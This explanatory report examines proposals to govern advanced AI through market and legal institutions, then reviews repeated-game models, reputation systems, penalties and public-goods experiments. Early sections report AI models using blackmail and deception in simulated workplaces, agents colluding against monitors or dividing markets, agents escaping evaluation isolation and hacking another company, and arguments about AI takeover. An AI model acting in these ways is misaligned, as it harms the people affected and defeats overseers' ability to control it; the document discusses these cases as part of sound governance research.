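# Markets and legal systems as a template for governing advanced AI

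## What is the proposal, and which AI problems is it meant to solve?

Markets, courts, contracts and corporations allow strangers to trade, lend, hire and settle disputes. A shopkeeper can usually rely on a distant supplier without knowing whether the supplier is honest, because the supplier has signed a contract, has a reputation to protect and can be taken to court. Researchers in law, economics, sociology and computer science now propose to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way. Developers have so far tried to get good behaviour mainly by training each model. The researchers would also use rules, identities, sanctions, trade and liability.

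*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a short essay in *Science* by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), argues that human societies rely on courtrooms, markets and bureaucracies rather than individual virtue, and that AI on a large scale will need digital equivalents. It contrasts these institutions with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard training method in which people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. The essay likens RLHF to a parent correcting a child, a two-party arrangement that it says cannot scale to billions of AI systems. It says a courtroom scales better because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are defined roles, so a trial can go ahead whoever fills them.

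The proposal is an analogy more than a finding. The essay's experimental evidence is about how models reason. Some reasoning models produce something like a debate among several points of view before they answer, and part of their accuracy comes from it. That evidence doesn't establish whether a courtroom made of software would restrain a system whose goals conflicted with the rules.

### The terms

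*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) follows the economist Douglass North in defining an institution as a constraint that people devise to structure their dealings with one another. The definition covers formal rules such as laws, informal rules such as customs, and whatever enforces them. Traffic law, with its police and fines, is an institution. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield also counts office talk about whether a colleague should have left the milk out. In the AI talk *Alignment is social* (2025), Hadfield deliberately used the word broadly, for everything from courts and legislatures to the hunter-gatherer rule that everyone in camp eats when there is food. Others go further and include the permission settings inside a piece of software. This breadth is useful, but evidence about one kind of institution may not apply to another. Evidence that gossip keeps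 an office kitchen tidy is not evidence that courts work, and neither would be strong evidence about permission settings.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a fairly general instruction, makes a plan and carries it out by itself using tools, for example by sending emails, running code or making purchases. A system that books a holiday on request, rather than only suggesting ideas for one, is an agent in this sense. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, illustrates the ambition for agents with a challenge from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, to give a system $100,000 and have it make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. She points out that to do this, the agent might have to commission market research, sign supply contracts, arrange warehousing and insurance, hire people and set prices.

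The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A family selling its house is the principal of its estate agent, and the holidaymaker is the principal of the booking system. Economists and lawyers used the word "agent" long before computer scientists did, largely because agents often serve themselves at the principal's expense.

Alignment means getting an AI system's goals and conduct to match what people intend. Hadfield explains why this is difficult with an old example from AI safety research. A robot learns to carry boxes across a room, earning a reward for each one. When a vase later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in its training concerned vases. A human paid a dollar a box would walk round the vase, even though the contract didn't mention vases either. The worker can foresee docked pay, dismissal and a bad local reputation, and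 these consequences fill the gap in the contract.

Institutional alignment seeks good conduct from AI systems through rules, roles and checks like those that surround that worker, as well as through training. Similarly, a company audits expense claims even though it tries to hire honest people. Chai pictures two cities. One has no property rights or traffic rules, so every encounter needs a policeman. In the other, such rules make honest dealing more worthwhile than cheating, and the police handle the remaining cases. He places current alignment training in the first city. The comparison slightly overstates what institutions can do, because they also depend on something inside the model. The worker walks round the vase because the consequences exist and because he can imagine them. Hadfield calls this ability normative competence and wants developers to build it into AI.

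### Why training alone may fall short

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case against relying on training, and names three problems. The first is that a model can learn a different goal from the one its developers intended. In an experiment with the video game CoinRun, researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents ran skilfully past the obstacles to the right-hand end and ignored the coin. The second problem is that a model under pressure may treat its safety instructions as optional. In simulated workplaces, models including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, used blackmail and deception when these served an apparent objective, while acknowledging that they were breaking policy.

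The third problem can arise even when no single model is faulty. Agents that behave well in isolation can drift into joint behaviour that nobody wanted, as when trading agents divide a market between them without being told to. An inspector who tests the agents one at a time will miss this. Pierucci and colleagues therefore want to ask which environments make compliance the agent's best choice, rather than which training elicits compliant answers.

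Krier, a specialist in frontier AI governance, adds another reason in a guest essay for the Cosmos Institute. Much early thinking about AI safety assumed one decisively powerful system, which its makers had to get right the first time. Krier instead sees many agents, built by many parties for many principals. Even if the leading laboratories solved alignment tomorrow, training highly capable agents would still get cheaper, some training recipe somewhere would contain a bug, some firms would be reckless and some people would deliberately build malicious agents. Anyone dealing with a stranger's agent would therefore need protection that doesn't depend on the agent's good character, roughly as the shopkeeper does with the distant supplier.

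### Agents, companies and states

The proposal covers at least three different things that one might want to govern, and its advocates do not always keep them apart.

The first is AI agents' dealings with one another and with people. If an agent signs a supply contract and the goods never arrive, the supplier or customer on the other side needs to know whom it contracted with and whom it can sue. The obvious candidate is the user who sent the agent out, but Hadfield asks how anybody would find that user. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a report by the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, and they warn that people harmed by an untraceable agent have no recourse.

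Companies that build AI are hard to regulate because a few private firms hold most of the knowledge about the most capable models, behind trade secrets and confidentiality agreements. By contrast, a regulator can buy a car, crash it and take it apart, and the science needed to understand the wreck is public. For AI companies, Hadfield proposes a market of licensed private regulators and a confidential national register of frontier models (the most advanced ones), which would let a government see what companies are building. She deliberately keeps the register of agents separate, because its purpose is to let a court find somebody to hold to account.

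The third case, and the least developed, is competition between states over AI. In *AI safety and governance*, Hadfield mentions work with colleagues in the International Dialogues on AI Safety on legal infrastructure at the global level. But while a company answers to the courts of the country where it does business, no court has police who can enforce its rulings against the great powers, so something else has to hold them to their agreements.

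Success or failure with one of these does not imply the same result with another. A register of agents could work perfectly, with every purchase traced to a paying human, while a developer trained its next model carelessly. Strict and competent regulation of that developer would not bind a rival state. The lack of a world court is no reason to doubt that a customer could recover money from the owner of a dishonest shopping agent. Some cases combine these problems. For example, Evans and colleagues imagine a labour department's AI auditing a corporation's hiring algorithm for bias. An argument about such a case has to deal with both the AI system as enforcer and the company under inspection.

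### Who holds what

Hadfield thinks people's judgements about what is acceptable come from shared social processes that change over time. The rules on wearing masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, changed within months. She therefore disagrees with the common approach to alignment, in which developers extract preferences from people, or from a written document, and put them into a model. A model that had memorised an early version of the mask rules would soon have been wrong. In her view, an aligned agent is one that can understand a community's institutions and keep up with them, much as a newcomer to a country does. Law's role is to supply the infrastructure that any rule about AI needs to work, meaning registers, identities and procedures.

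An audience member worried that institutions full of AI agents would gradually lose their connection to humans. Hadfield replied that aligning AI with human institutions does not mean giving AI a place in them. But she conceded that US law gave corporations personhood and then free-speech rights, and said the country failed to develop institutions able to control the most powerful corporations. This is an awkward precedent for her proposal, which borrows from corporate law.

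Krier calls model alignment "necessary, but arguably insufficient" and wants designers to split work among many agents with narrow permissions, fixed communication channels and independent checkers. Designers can replace a weak checker in an afternoon, whereas correcting a model may take another round of training.

The most literal use of the template is probably *Governance by Design* (2026), which prescribes sixteen social institutions for a society of agents across the internet, based on a scheme by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. One of them, for example, allocates capital and is supposed to prevent runaway computing costs and free-riding. It is hard to see why a list drawn up to describe human societies should fit software so neatly. Törnberg (2026) is more cautious in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, arguing that principles from human institutions "cannot simply be assumed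 to work" for AI agents. He treats them as hypotheses and notes that researchers can test them by placing matched populations of agents, with the same models and tasks, under different rules and comparing the results, which is rarely possible with human societies. He built MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents, partly to make such comparisons possible, so he has a stake in this research, but the method does not depend on his journal.

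Others doubt that the proposal would work with AIs much more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that one AI may come to dominate, leaving no society of AIs in need of laws. If there are many AIs, they may well respect one another's property but not humans'. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't call him a thief and refuse to trade with him, and an AI that robbed humans might likewise keep the trust of other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. Most people would expect the humans to take over eventually, even if nobody could say when.

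Krier disputes the general form of this objection, that a clever enough model will talk its way past any monitor. He argues that designers can limit what models communicate until there is almost no room for persuasion, for example by letting one agent send another only a yes or a no. He compares the objection to thinking that a fast enough car can get past a speed bump by accelerating. He admits that nobody has yet solved the problem of agents colluding against their monitors, and that human institutions themselves decay.

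The two sides are partly talking about different situations. A speed bump works because someone other than the driver builds the road, whereas in the city of the mice, the humans build the roads and everything else. Krier therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about who controls the surroundings in which AI systems act, and for how long. At present developers own the computers and write the permissions, which favours Krier's view, although in July 2026 agents in an OpenAI evaluation escaped their intended isolation and broke into another company's systems. Neither analogy can settle what happens with far more capable systems.

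### A test for the template

Törnberg's caution can be turned into a test of whether a human institution is a workable template for AI. It is workable if the conditions that made it work among people also hold for AI, or if somebody can create them. The test applies to one institution and one target at a time.

Reputation works among merchants because a merchant who cheats is still the same merchant next year. Törnberg notes that AI agents can be copied, replaced or reconfigured, so they don't have this continuity by default. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu propose identity records that would tie each agent to its principal and follow it as it splits, multiplies or merges with others, whether it lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Such records would provide at least part of that continuity, but the necessary infrastructure is at an early stage.

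Damages work only if the wrongdoer has assets to pay them. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that the law treats as a person. The manufacturer could then tell the victim to collect from the car, which has no money. Corporations only partly avoid this problem, and Chesterman thinks they are a poor comparison anyway, because one can trace a corporation's decisions to the people in it. He would rather keep humans liable and require financial security for the harm their systems may do.

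Krier expects penalties to work better on AI agents than on people because developers can monitor and test agents more closely than an employer can an employee. A developer can cheaply come close to reading every message an agent sends, and to copying the agent to see how it behaves when nothing indicates that it is being watched. Experiments would have to show whether agents respond to penalties in the way his argument requires.

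The hardest condition to meet seems to be having an enforcer stronger than the party that owes. A court can make a debtor pay because the state behind it is stronger than the debtor. Registers and contracts can record who owes what to whom, but they don't by themselves let the creditor collect. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, who favour the institutional approach, accept that people will find AI systems harder to understand and oversee as the systems become more capable, faster and more numerous.

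## How did markets and courts get strangers to cooperate?

Merchants traded over long distances for centuries before any court could reliably make a distant debtor pay. Economists usually begin explaining how they managed with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people each choose whether to deal honestly or cheat. Suppose two traders agree to swap goods by ship. If both send what they promised, each gains 3. If both send shoddy goods, each gains 1. If one cheats and the other is honest, the cheat gains 5 and the honest trader gets 0. Each trader therefore gains more by cheating, whether the other is honest (5 rather than 3) or cheats (1 rather than 0). Two traders who deal only once and care only about their own gain will both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have gained 3 each by dealing honestly.

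### Dealing more than once

Repetition can change this. Suppose each trader deals honestly until the other cheats, then cheats in every later round. The payoff for cheating an honest partner is T (5 here), the payoff when both are honest is R (3), and the payoff when both cheat is P (1). Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a trader puts on the next round compared with this one. A trader who is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round has a low δ.

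Staying honest for ever is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

Cheating now brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Honesty is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives the condition

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the numbers above, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. A trader whose δ is 0.5 gets 6 from either honesty or cheating. A trader with a δ of 0.8 gets 15 from honesty and 9 from cheating, while one with a δ of 0.2 gets 3.75 from honesty and 5.25 from cheating.

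The condition makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two traders who each expect the other to cheat will both cheat, however patient they are. Cooperation also fails if both traders know which round is the last. They will both cheat in that round because no trade follows it, so they have no reason to be honest in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Most traders can't count on meeting the same person again. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) show in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* that they can still cooperate if everyone in the trading community knows how everyone else has behaved. If a trader cheats, the next merchant he meets punishes him, even though that merchant may never have met the victim. The merchant has a reason to do so because the community also treats failing to punish as an offence. The arithmetic is then much the same as before, except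 that the whole community takes the place of the single partner.

### Cheats who change their names

This cooperation breaks down if cheats can return under new names. If traders trust newcomers, someone who cheats and changes names every round gets 5 each time, while honest traders get 3. Cheating is then the better choice at every value of δ, because it brings no later loss.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem on the early internet, where people could change their names with a few keystrokes. They mention a woman who joined an online support group claiming to have an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the members discovered she was lying, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to another group. When last heard from, she was claiming to be dying of AIDS.

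The usual remedy is to attach a cost to taking a new name. In the example above, the cheat gains an extra 2 now and bears the cost F in the next round, so deterring him requires δF ≥ 2. For a trader with a δ of 0.8, F must be at least 2.5. Communities often impose this cost by treating newcomers badly. A new seller on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and a newcomer swapping playing cards by post has to send his first. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no system with free name changes can do much better than treating newcomers badly. In their model, people who stay a long time lose little, about half of one honest round's earnings over their whole membership, but honest newcomers bear this loss along with the cheats.

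Other solutions have drawbacks too. A rule that everybody stops cooperating after a single act of cheating works without names, but one typing mistake would end cooperation for the whole community. Monetary entry fees keep out poor people and may not deter rich ones. Friedman and Resnick prefer a trusted intermediary that issues each person one permanent pseudonym per community. Encryption lets the intermediary certify the name without learning what it is. Members keep their privacy but cannot start afresh under a new name. The intermediary must be able to tell applicants apart, which would be harder with AI agents that their owners can copy.

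### Reputation and private judges

A medieval merchant who sent goods overseas often had to entrust them to an agent, who could steal them. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, explains how the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants in the Mediterranean, managed to employ such agents in the eleventh century. In his account, they formed a coalition based on shared expectations, unwritten agreements and a way of passing on news about who had behaved badly. Reason's *Trading on Reputation* describes a quarrel between two of them, Sumhun and Joseph, either of whom could be the principal in one deal and the agent in another. If such an agent stole, he would risk losing future commissions and the goods he had entrusted to other members. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, dispute that the coalition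 existed and find that the traders used formal courts.

Gossip works less well as a community grows. Milgrom and colleagues therefore start from an extreme case, in which no two traders ever meet twice and each knows only about his own past dealings. Everybody cheats. They then add a judge who keeps records but has no police. They took the idea from the law merchant, the commercial code that medieval merchants are supposed to have developed for themselves, although Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, notes doubts that such a code existed. A round of trade in the model goes like this:

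1. Each trader may pay the judge a fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
2. The two trade, and each deals honestly or cheats.
3. A victim can complain to the judge, at his own expense, but only if he paid the fee in step 1.
4. The judge establishes what happened and awards damages to an honest victim.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force him.
6. The judge records any refusal, and traders who later ask about the cheat won't deal honestly with him.

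In one of the paper's numerical examples, the system only just works. An honest round is worth 1 to each trader before fees, and cheating an honest partner is worth 7. The judge's fee is a third, a complaint costs 3, and half of whatever the cheat pays is lost before it reaches the victim, perhaps because he has to sell land quickly. The cheat must pay 6 to cancel his extra gain. The victim then receives 3, just enough to make complaining worthwhile. The cheat pays because refusing would shut him out of later trade. If his δ is 0.9, that trade is worth two-thirds × 0.9 / 0.1, or 6, so he is just willing to pay. If his δ were 0.8, it would be worth only about 2.7. He would refuse to pay, so victims would stop complaining and honest trade would end.

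The fee solves a problem that the simpler systems leave unsolved. Checking a stranger's record helps everybody because it penalizes past cheating, so each trader might prefer to leave the checking to others. But in this system, a trader who doesn't check can't complain if he is cheated, and his partner knows he could cheat him without facing a complaint. Once the system is working, nobody cheats, so nobody has to pay damages and the fee is the only running cost.

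The contents of the record also matter. If it lists only refusals to cooperate, a merchant who refuses to deal with a known cheat will look like a cheat himself. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, prove that records of what both parties did in each encounter can support a wider range of behaviour than records of one party's acts alone.

A judge might also be dishonest and threaten to report a false debt unless an honest trader bribes him. Milgrom and colleagues show that the trader may do better to refuse, if he expects that paying once would bring endless demands. The judge then gains nothing from the threat and loses a customer. Milgrom and colleagues are less confident about the case where a cheat bribes the judge to hide a real unpaid judgment, because both profit.

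Later, states could seize a debtor's property or put him in jail. Milgrom and colleagues think this mainly made enforcement cheaper, since merchants no longer had to pay to check every partner. Even before then, some private systems could use some force. The Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade around 1200, controlled who came in and locked up merchants caught cheating. The fairs had less power over a merchant who had gone home, and one who cheated at a smaller fair could return to Champagne in good standing.

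### Law as a shared standard

The law merchant model assumes everybody agrees on what cheating is. In practice, a manufacturer with almost no stock may think a delivery four days late has ruined the deal, while one with a full warehouse hardly notices. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) describes an account of law, developed over several papers, that starts from this kind of disagreement.

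The basic model has one seller, two buyers and no police. The seller sometimes has a chance to save money by delivering something worse. Suppose this saves him 12, he normally earns 10 a round from each buyer, and he values money earned next round at 0.9 times money earned now (δ = 0.9). If only the cheated buyer stays away for the next round, the seller loses 9, so cheating still pays. If both buyers stay away, he loses 18, so cheating doesn't pay. But the second buyer would have to give up a profitable purchase for the sake of a stranger, when she hasn't been harmed herself and, in this model, doesn't care about the first buyer.

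A public standard gives the second buyer a reason to join a boycott when the seller cheats the other buyer. An institution such as a court, a guild or a council of village elders announces which deliveries are wrongful, but punishes nobody itself. If the second buyer ignored a boycott, the other buyer and the seller would infer that the standard no longer suited her. They would expect no more joint boycotts, so the seller could cheat both buyers freely. She keeps her own protection by not buying from the seller for a round. This is worthwhile only if the standard matches her own idea of cheating often enough and she thinks the other buyer is likely to keep supporting it.

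Hadfield and Weingast use this to explain several features that philosophers associate with the rule of law. Rules have to be general and stable so that people can predict how a new case will turn out. A single authority must have the final say, because buyers who follow different authorities won't boycott the same seller. People also need a way to tell the court about their own circumstances, or the standard will gradually stop reflecting what they care about.

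The model also implies that the standard only has to serve the people whose help is needed to punish violators. If two aristocratic buyers can ruin a seller by themselves, the law can be stable without protecting peasants from him.

I am less sure how far the argument extends to large crowds.

Each buyer has less reason to make the sacrifice when there are ten thousand buyers than when there are two, because one absence would hardly be noticed among ten thousand but can end a boycott between two.

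### Penalties

Where a state can impose fines or prison, the calculation no longer depends on future trade. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from other uses of his time. If p is the probability of conviction, f the penalty and Y the gain from the offence, his expected utility is

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

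where U measures how much he values each outcome. For somebody who is indifferent to risk and would otherwise gain nothing, this comes down to comparing Y with p × f. The law deters him if the probability of the penalty times its size exceeds the gain.

Suppose a factory owner can save $1,000 by dumping waste in a river. If the chance of conviction is 10% and the fine is $5,000, the expected penalty is $500, so he dumps the waste. To deter him, the state must raise the fine above $10,000 or the chance of conviction above 20%. If he owns only $2,000, a fine can't take more than that, so the chance of conviction must exceed 50%.

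Large fines cost little more to impose than small ones, whereas police and courts are expensive. Becker points out that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would therefore be to catch very few of them and punish those few very severely. His reason for not doing this is that judges and researchers generally find that offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the penalty. In his theory, this means that offenders like risk and will gamble on a small chance of a terrible punishment. His approach also implies that better pay for lawful work reduces crime, because an offender then gives up more by offending.

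### Prices, bargains and companies

Hayek (1945) argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge needed to decide, for example, how much tin to buy is scattered among many people, and that no central planner could gather it in time. Prices make much of this gathering unnecessary. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it or switch to something else. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. In this way, people who have never met adjust to one another's circumstances by looking only at the price and their own business.

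A price can leave out harm to people outside the sale, such as a village downstream of the mine. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase discusses such harms using the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. Suppose the cattle do $100 of damage a year, and the rancher could prevent it by using another pasture for $60. If the law makes him liable for the damage, he moves the cattle. If it doesn't, the farmer can pay him $80 to move them, and both are better off. The cattle move in either case, and the law determines only who pays.

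But suppose negotiating and enforcing a deal costs $50. The deal would save only $40, so the two neighbours don't make it, and the cattle move only if the rancher is liable. The assignment of the right therefore affects what happens as well as who pays. North observes in *Institutions, transaction costs, and the rise of merchant empires* that such costs depend on the institutions and technology people have created. For example, clear property titles and standard contracts reduce them. If nobody has settled who holds the right, the neighbours may not even agree on who should pay whom.

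Corporations reduce these costs further. The law treats a corporation as a person that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. A supplier can sign one contract with a company instead of investigating ten thousand shareholders, and the company keeps its debts and reputation when the shareholders die or sell. Being able to sell a name also eases the problem of the final round. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which a trader about to leave the market stays honest because he hopes to sell his good name.

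Corporate personhood can also weaken incentives to behave well. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, so a company with few assets can cause harm that nobody will compensate. Where registering a company is cheap, a fraudster can let one fail and open another the next day.

### Rulers who bind themselves

A state strong enough to make debtors pay can also refuse to pay its own debts. English kings in the seventeenth century forced subjects to lend them money, and in 1672 Charles II suspended most payments to his creditors. A king who expected to borrow again had some reason to repay, but in a war or a financial crisis he might value this year's money so much more than future loans that his δ in the repeated game fell below the threshold.

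North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) argues that the political settlement after the revolution of 1688 made the Crown's promises believable. Parliament had removed James II, which showed later monarchs that they could lose the throne too. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent for taxes, and it soon lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Many members of Parliament were property owners who had their own reasons to oppose a default on the Crown's debts.

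Suppose a king owes £100,000, and defaulting would lose him future loans worth £80,000 to him. He gains by defaulting, so sensible lenders stay away. If Parliament can also withhold taxes worth £50,000 when he defaults, defaulting costs him £130,000, so he repays. This restriction helps him because people will now lend to him. England's government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697, as the country fought an expensive war against France.

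This is a credible commitment, a promise that others can rely on because the promiser would be worse off breaking it than keeping it. The king's promises became more credible after 1688 because other people could now punish him for breaking them.

### The conditions

These mechanisms rely on six conditions, though not all of them need every one.

1. Lasting identity. The penalty or bad record must follow the person who earned it. If he can change his name, the new name has to cost him more than he gains by cheating, allowing for the fact that he pays later.
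2. Something to lose. This can be money, liberty, a good name or access to trade. A fine larger than everything the offender owns deters him no more than one that takes it all.
3. Detectable breaches. Somebody has to notice the breach and be able to prove it, and complaining must be worth the victim's trouble. People must also agree well enough on what counts as a breach.
4. Enforcers stronger than offenders. The enforcer may be a state with police, or a group of customers the seller can't do without. In England after 1688, Parliament had to be strong enough to resist the king.
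5. Gains from continued dealing. Boycotts deter only those who value future trade enough to give up the immediate gain from cheating. Fines and prison depend on this much less, provided that the state can reach the offender.
6. Separate interests among those who check one another. A judge who shares a cheat's profits won't report him, and a Parliament that gained from the king's defaults would have had little reason to stop them.

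## Did the institutions cause the cooperation, and can they be copied?

In theory, records, boycotts and fines can make selfish strangers behave honestly. It is harder to tell whether they did so in practice, because people who already trust one another may also find it easier to set up courts. Economists can avoid this problem in the laboratory by having the same people play a game with and without an institution, although the stakes are small and the players are usually students. Studies of villages and countries cover real institutions, but often leave it unclear whether the institution or the cooperation came first.

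### Paying to punish

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from the public goods game. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) used a version in which four anonymous players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so it returns 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it. If all four contribute everything, each gets 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. But if one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player gets 44 and the others get 24 each.

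Fehr and Gächter recruited 112 students in Zurich, who played ten rounds of this game and another ten in which they could punish one another. After seeing everyone's contributions, a player could assign punishment points, each of which cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token and ten points cost 30. The players couldn't recognise one another from round to round, so nobody could build a reputation as a punisher, and everybody knew which round was the last. Selfish players would never punish under these rules, because it costs money and brings nothing back, and with no punishment to fear, they would never contribute either.

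In groups that stayed together, students contributed an average of 7.5 of their 20 tokens without punishment and 17.0 with it. In the final round with punishment, 82.5% of players contributed all 20 tokens, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the final round without it. Punishment also worked in groups that the experimenters reshuffled every round, though less well (3.7 tokens without it and 11.5 with it). Some sessions began with punishment and others ended with it. Contributions rose as soon as the experimenters introduced it and fell as soon as they removed it, which is strong evidence that punishment caused the change.

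Anger probably explains why people paid to punish. In an earlier version of the paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) report that free riding made cooperators angry, and recall the 1979 oil crisis, when drivers got into fistfights in petrol queues and one was shot dead for pushing in. The trading models leave this anger out. Peer punishment in these experiments therefore depends on a human trait as well as on the rules, and someone who copies only the rules can't assume that the participants will have that trait.

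Punishment also destroys money, so at first groups earned less with it than without it. The groups that stayed together began to gain from it in the fourth round, and by the last round they earned about 20% more than without it.

Given this early loss, people might refuse to join a group that punishes. *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006) tested this with 84 people in groups of 12. Before each of 30 rounds, they chose between a regime without sanctions and one where members could spend tokens to punish or reward each other. Only 37% chose sanctions in the first round, but 93% did in the last. By then, members of the sanctioning regime were contributing 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earning 51.4 per round, close to the 52 they would get from full cooperation without punishment.

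People who dislike free riders may have joined the regime first, which would make the sanctions look more effective than they were. But almost everyone had joined by the end, including people who had avoided it at first. The comparison of final earnings is weaker evidence, because only six people were still outside the regime.

*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The results in five laboratories met all the criteria the team had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64% of people chose sanctions in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw, people under the sanctioning regime didn't earn significantly more than those outside it. The pandemic prevented planned sessions in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi.

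### Punishing the wrong people

The results depend on where these laboratories are. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Students played in fixed groups of four, for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. When punishment was allowed, a player could spend one token to take three from another player. The table gives the average contribution, out of 20 tokens, in eight of the cities.

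| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston when nobody could punish. When they could punish each other, the Boston students contributed almost twice as much as those in Muscat. The rules were identical, so the difference came from how people used them. Players in Boston punished almost only people who had contributed less than they had. In Muscat and Athens, many players also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, and in five of the 16 cities, being able to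 punish made no significant difference to contributions.

Revenge was one likely motive for punishing cooperators. Across the 16 cities, players who had just lost money to punishment spent more on punishing cooperators in the next round, presumably because they guessed that cooperators had punished them. Some players may also have resented generous people for making them look bad.

Antisocial punishment was more severe in countries where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. Herrmann and colleagues infer that peer punishment and public courts support each other. If so, peer punishment will work worst where people most need a substitute for the courts. The inference is plausible, but a comparison of 16 groups of students can't show whether good courts discourage revenge or whether people who avoid revenge build better courts.

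Other evidence supports this, with qualifications. The review article *Punishment* cites Balliet and Van Lange's analysis of studies from 18 societies, which found that punishment raised cooperation more in wealthier societies where people trust one another. The analysis also found signs that journals were more likely to publish studies in which punishment worked. The effect of punishment depends on the task as well as the culture. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) again found that antisocial punishment harmed cooperation in southern Europe when the players' contributions were added together. When the smallest contribution determined the result for the whole group, players punished much less and everyone gained.

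The largest test so far suggests that punishment usually isn't worth its cost. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants, varying 14 features at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could talk. On its earnings scale, 0 is what players earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everybody does, with no punishment costs in either case. In the first set of experiments, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had but lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. A second set, run to check the first, showed a smaller fall, from 0.72 to 0.68, which chance might explain.

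The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In the second set, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst version of the game and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best. Whether players could communicate predicted its effect better than any other single feature, but the effects of most features depended on other features. For example, the benefit of playing more rounds depended on whether the group could talk. A designer who wants to give people, or machines, the power to fine one another would therefore have to test the exact arrangement rather than rely on success in a similar setting.

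### Villages that wrote their own rules

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations. One of her examples in *Governing the Commons* (1990) is the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Anyone could check compliance by counting the cows, and the official who fined offenders had a reason to check because he kept half of each fine.

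Ostrom drew eight design principles from such cases. Successful communities clearly defined the resource's boundaries and who could use it. Their rules suited local conditions, and the people under the rules could help change them. Monitors were users themselves or answered to the users. Penalties began small and grew with repeated offences. Members had a cheap way to settle disputes, and outside governments accepted their right to organise. Larger systems had layers, with small groups inside bigger ones.

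*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked Ostrom's principles against 91 later studies, scoring each study from 1 (strong evidence against) to 5 (strong evidence in favour). The average was 3.73. Nine theoretical studies averaged 2.33, so much of the criticism came from argument more than from fieldwork. The review then examined 77 individual cases for whether each principle was present and whether the community had succeeded. For every principle, at least twice as many cases fitted Ostrom's account as contradicted it. The association was weakest for the layered structure.

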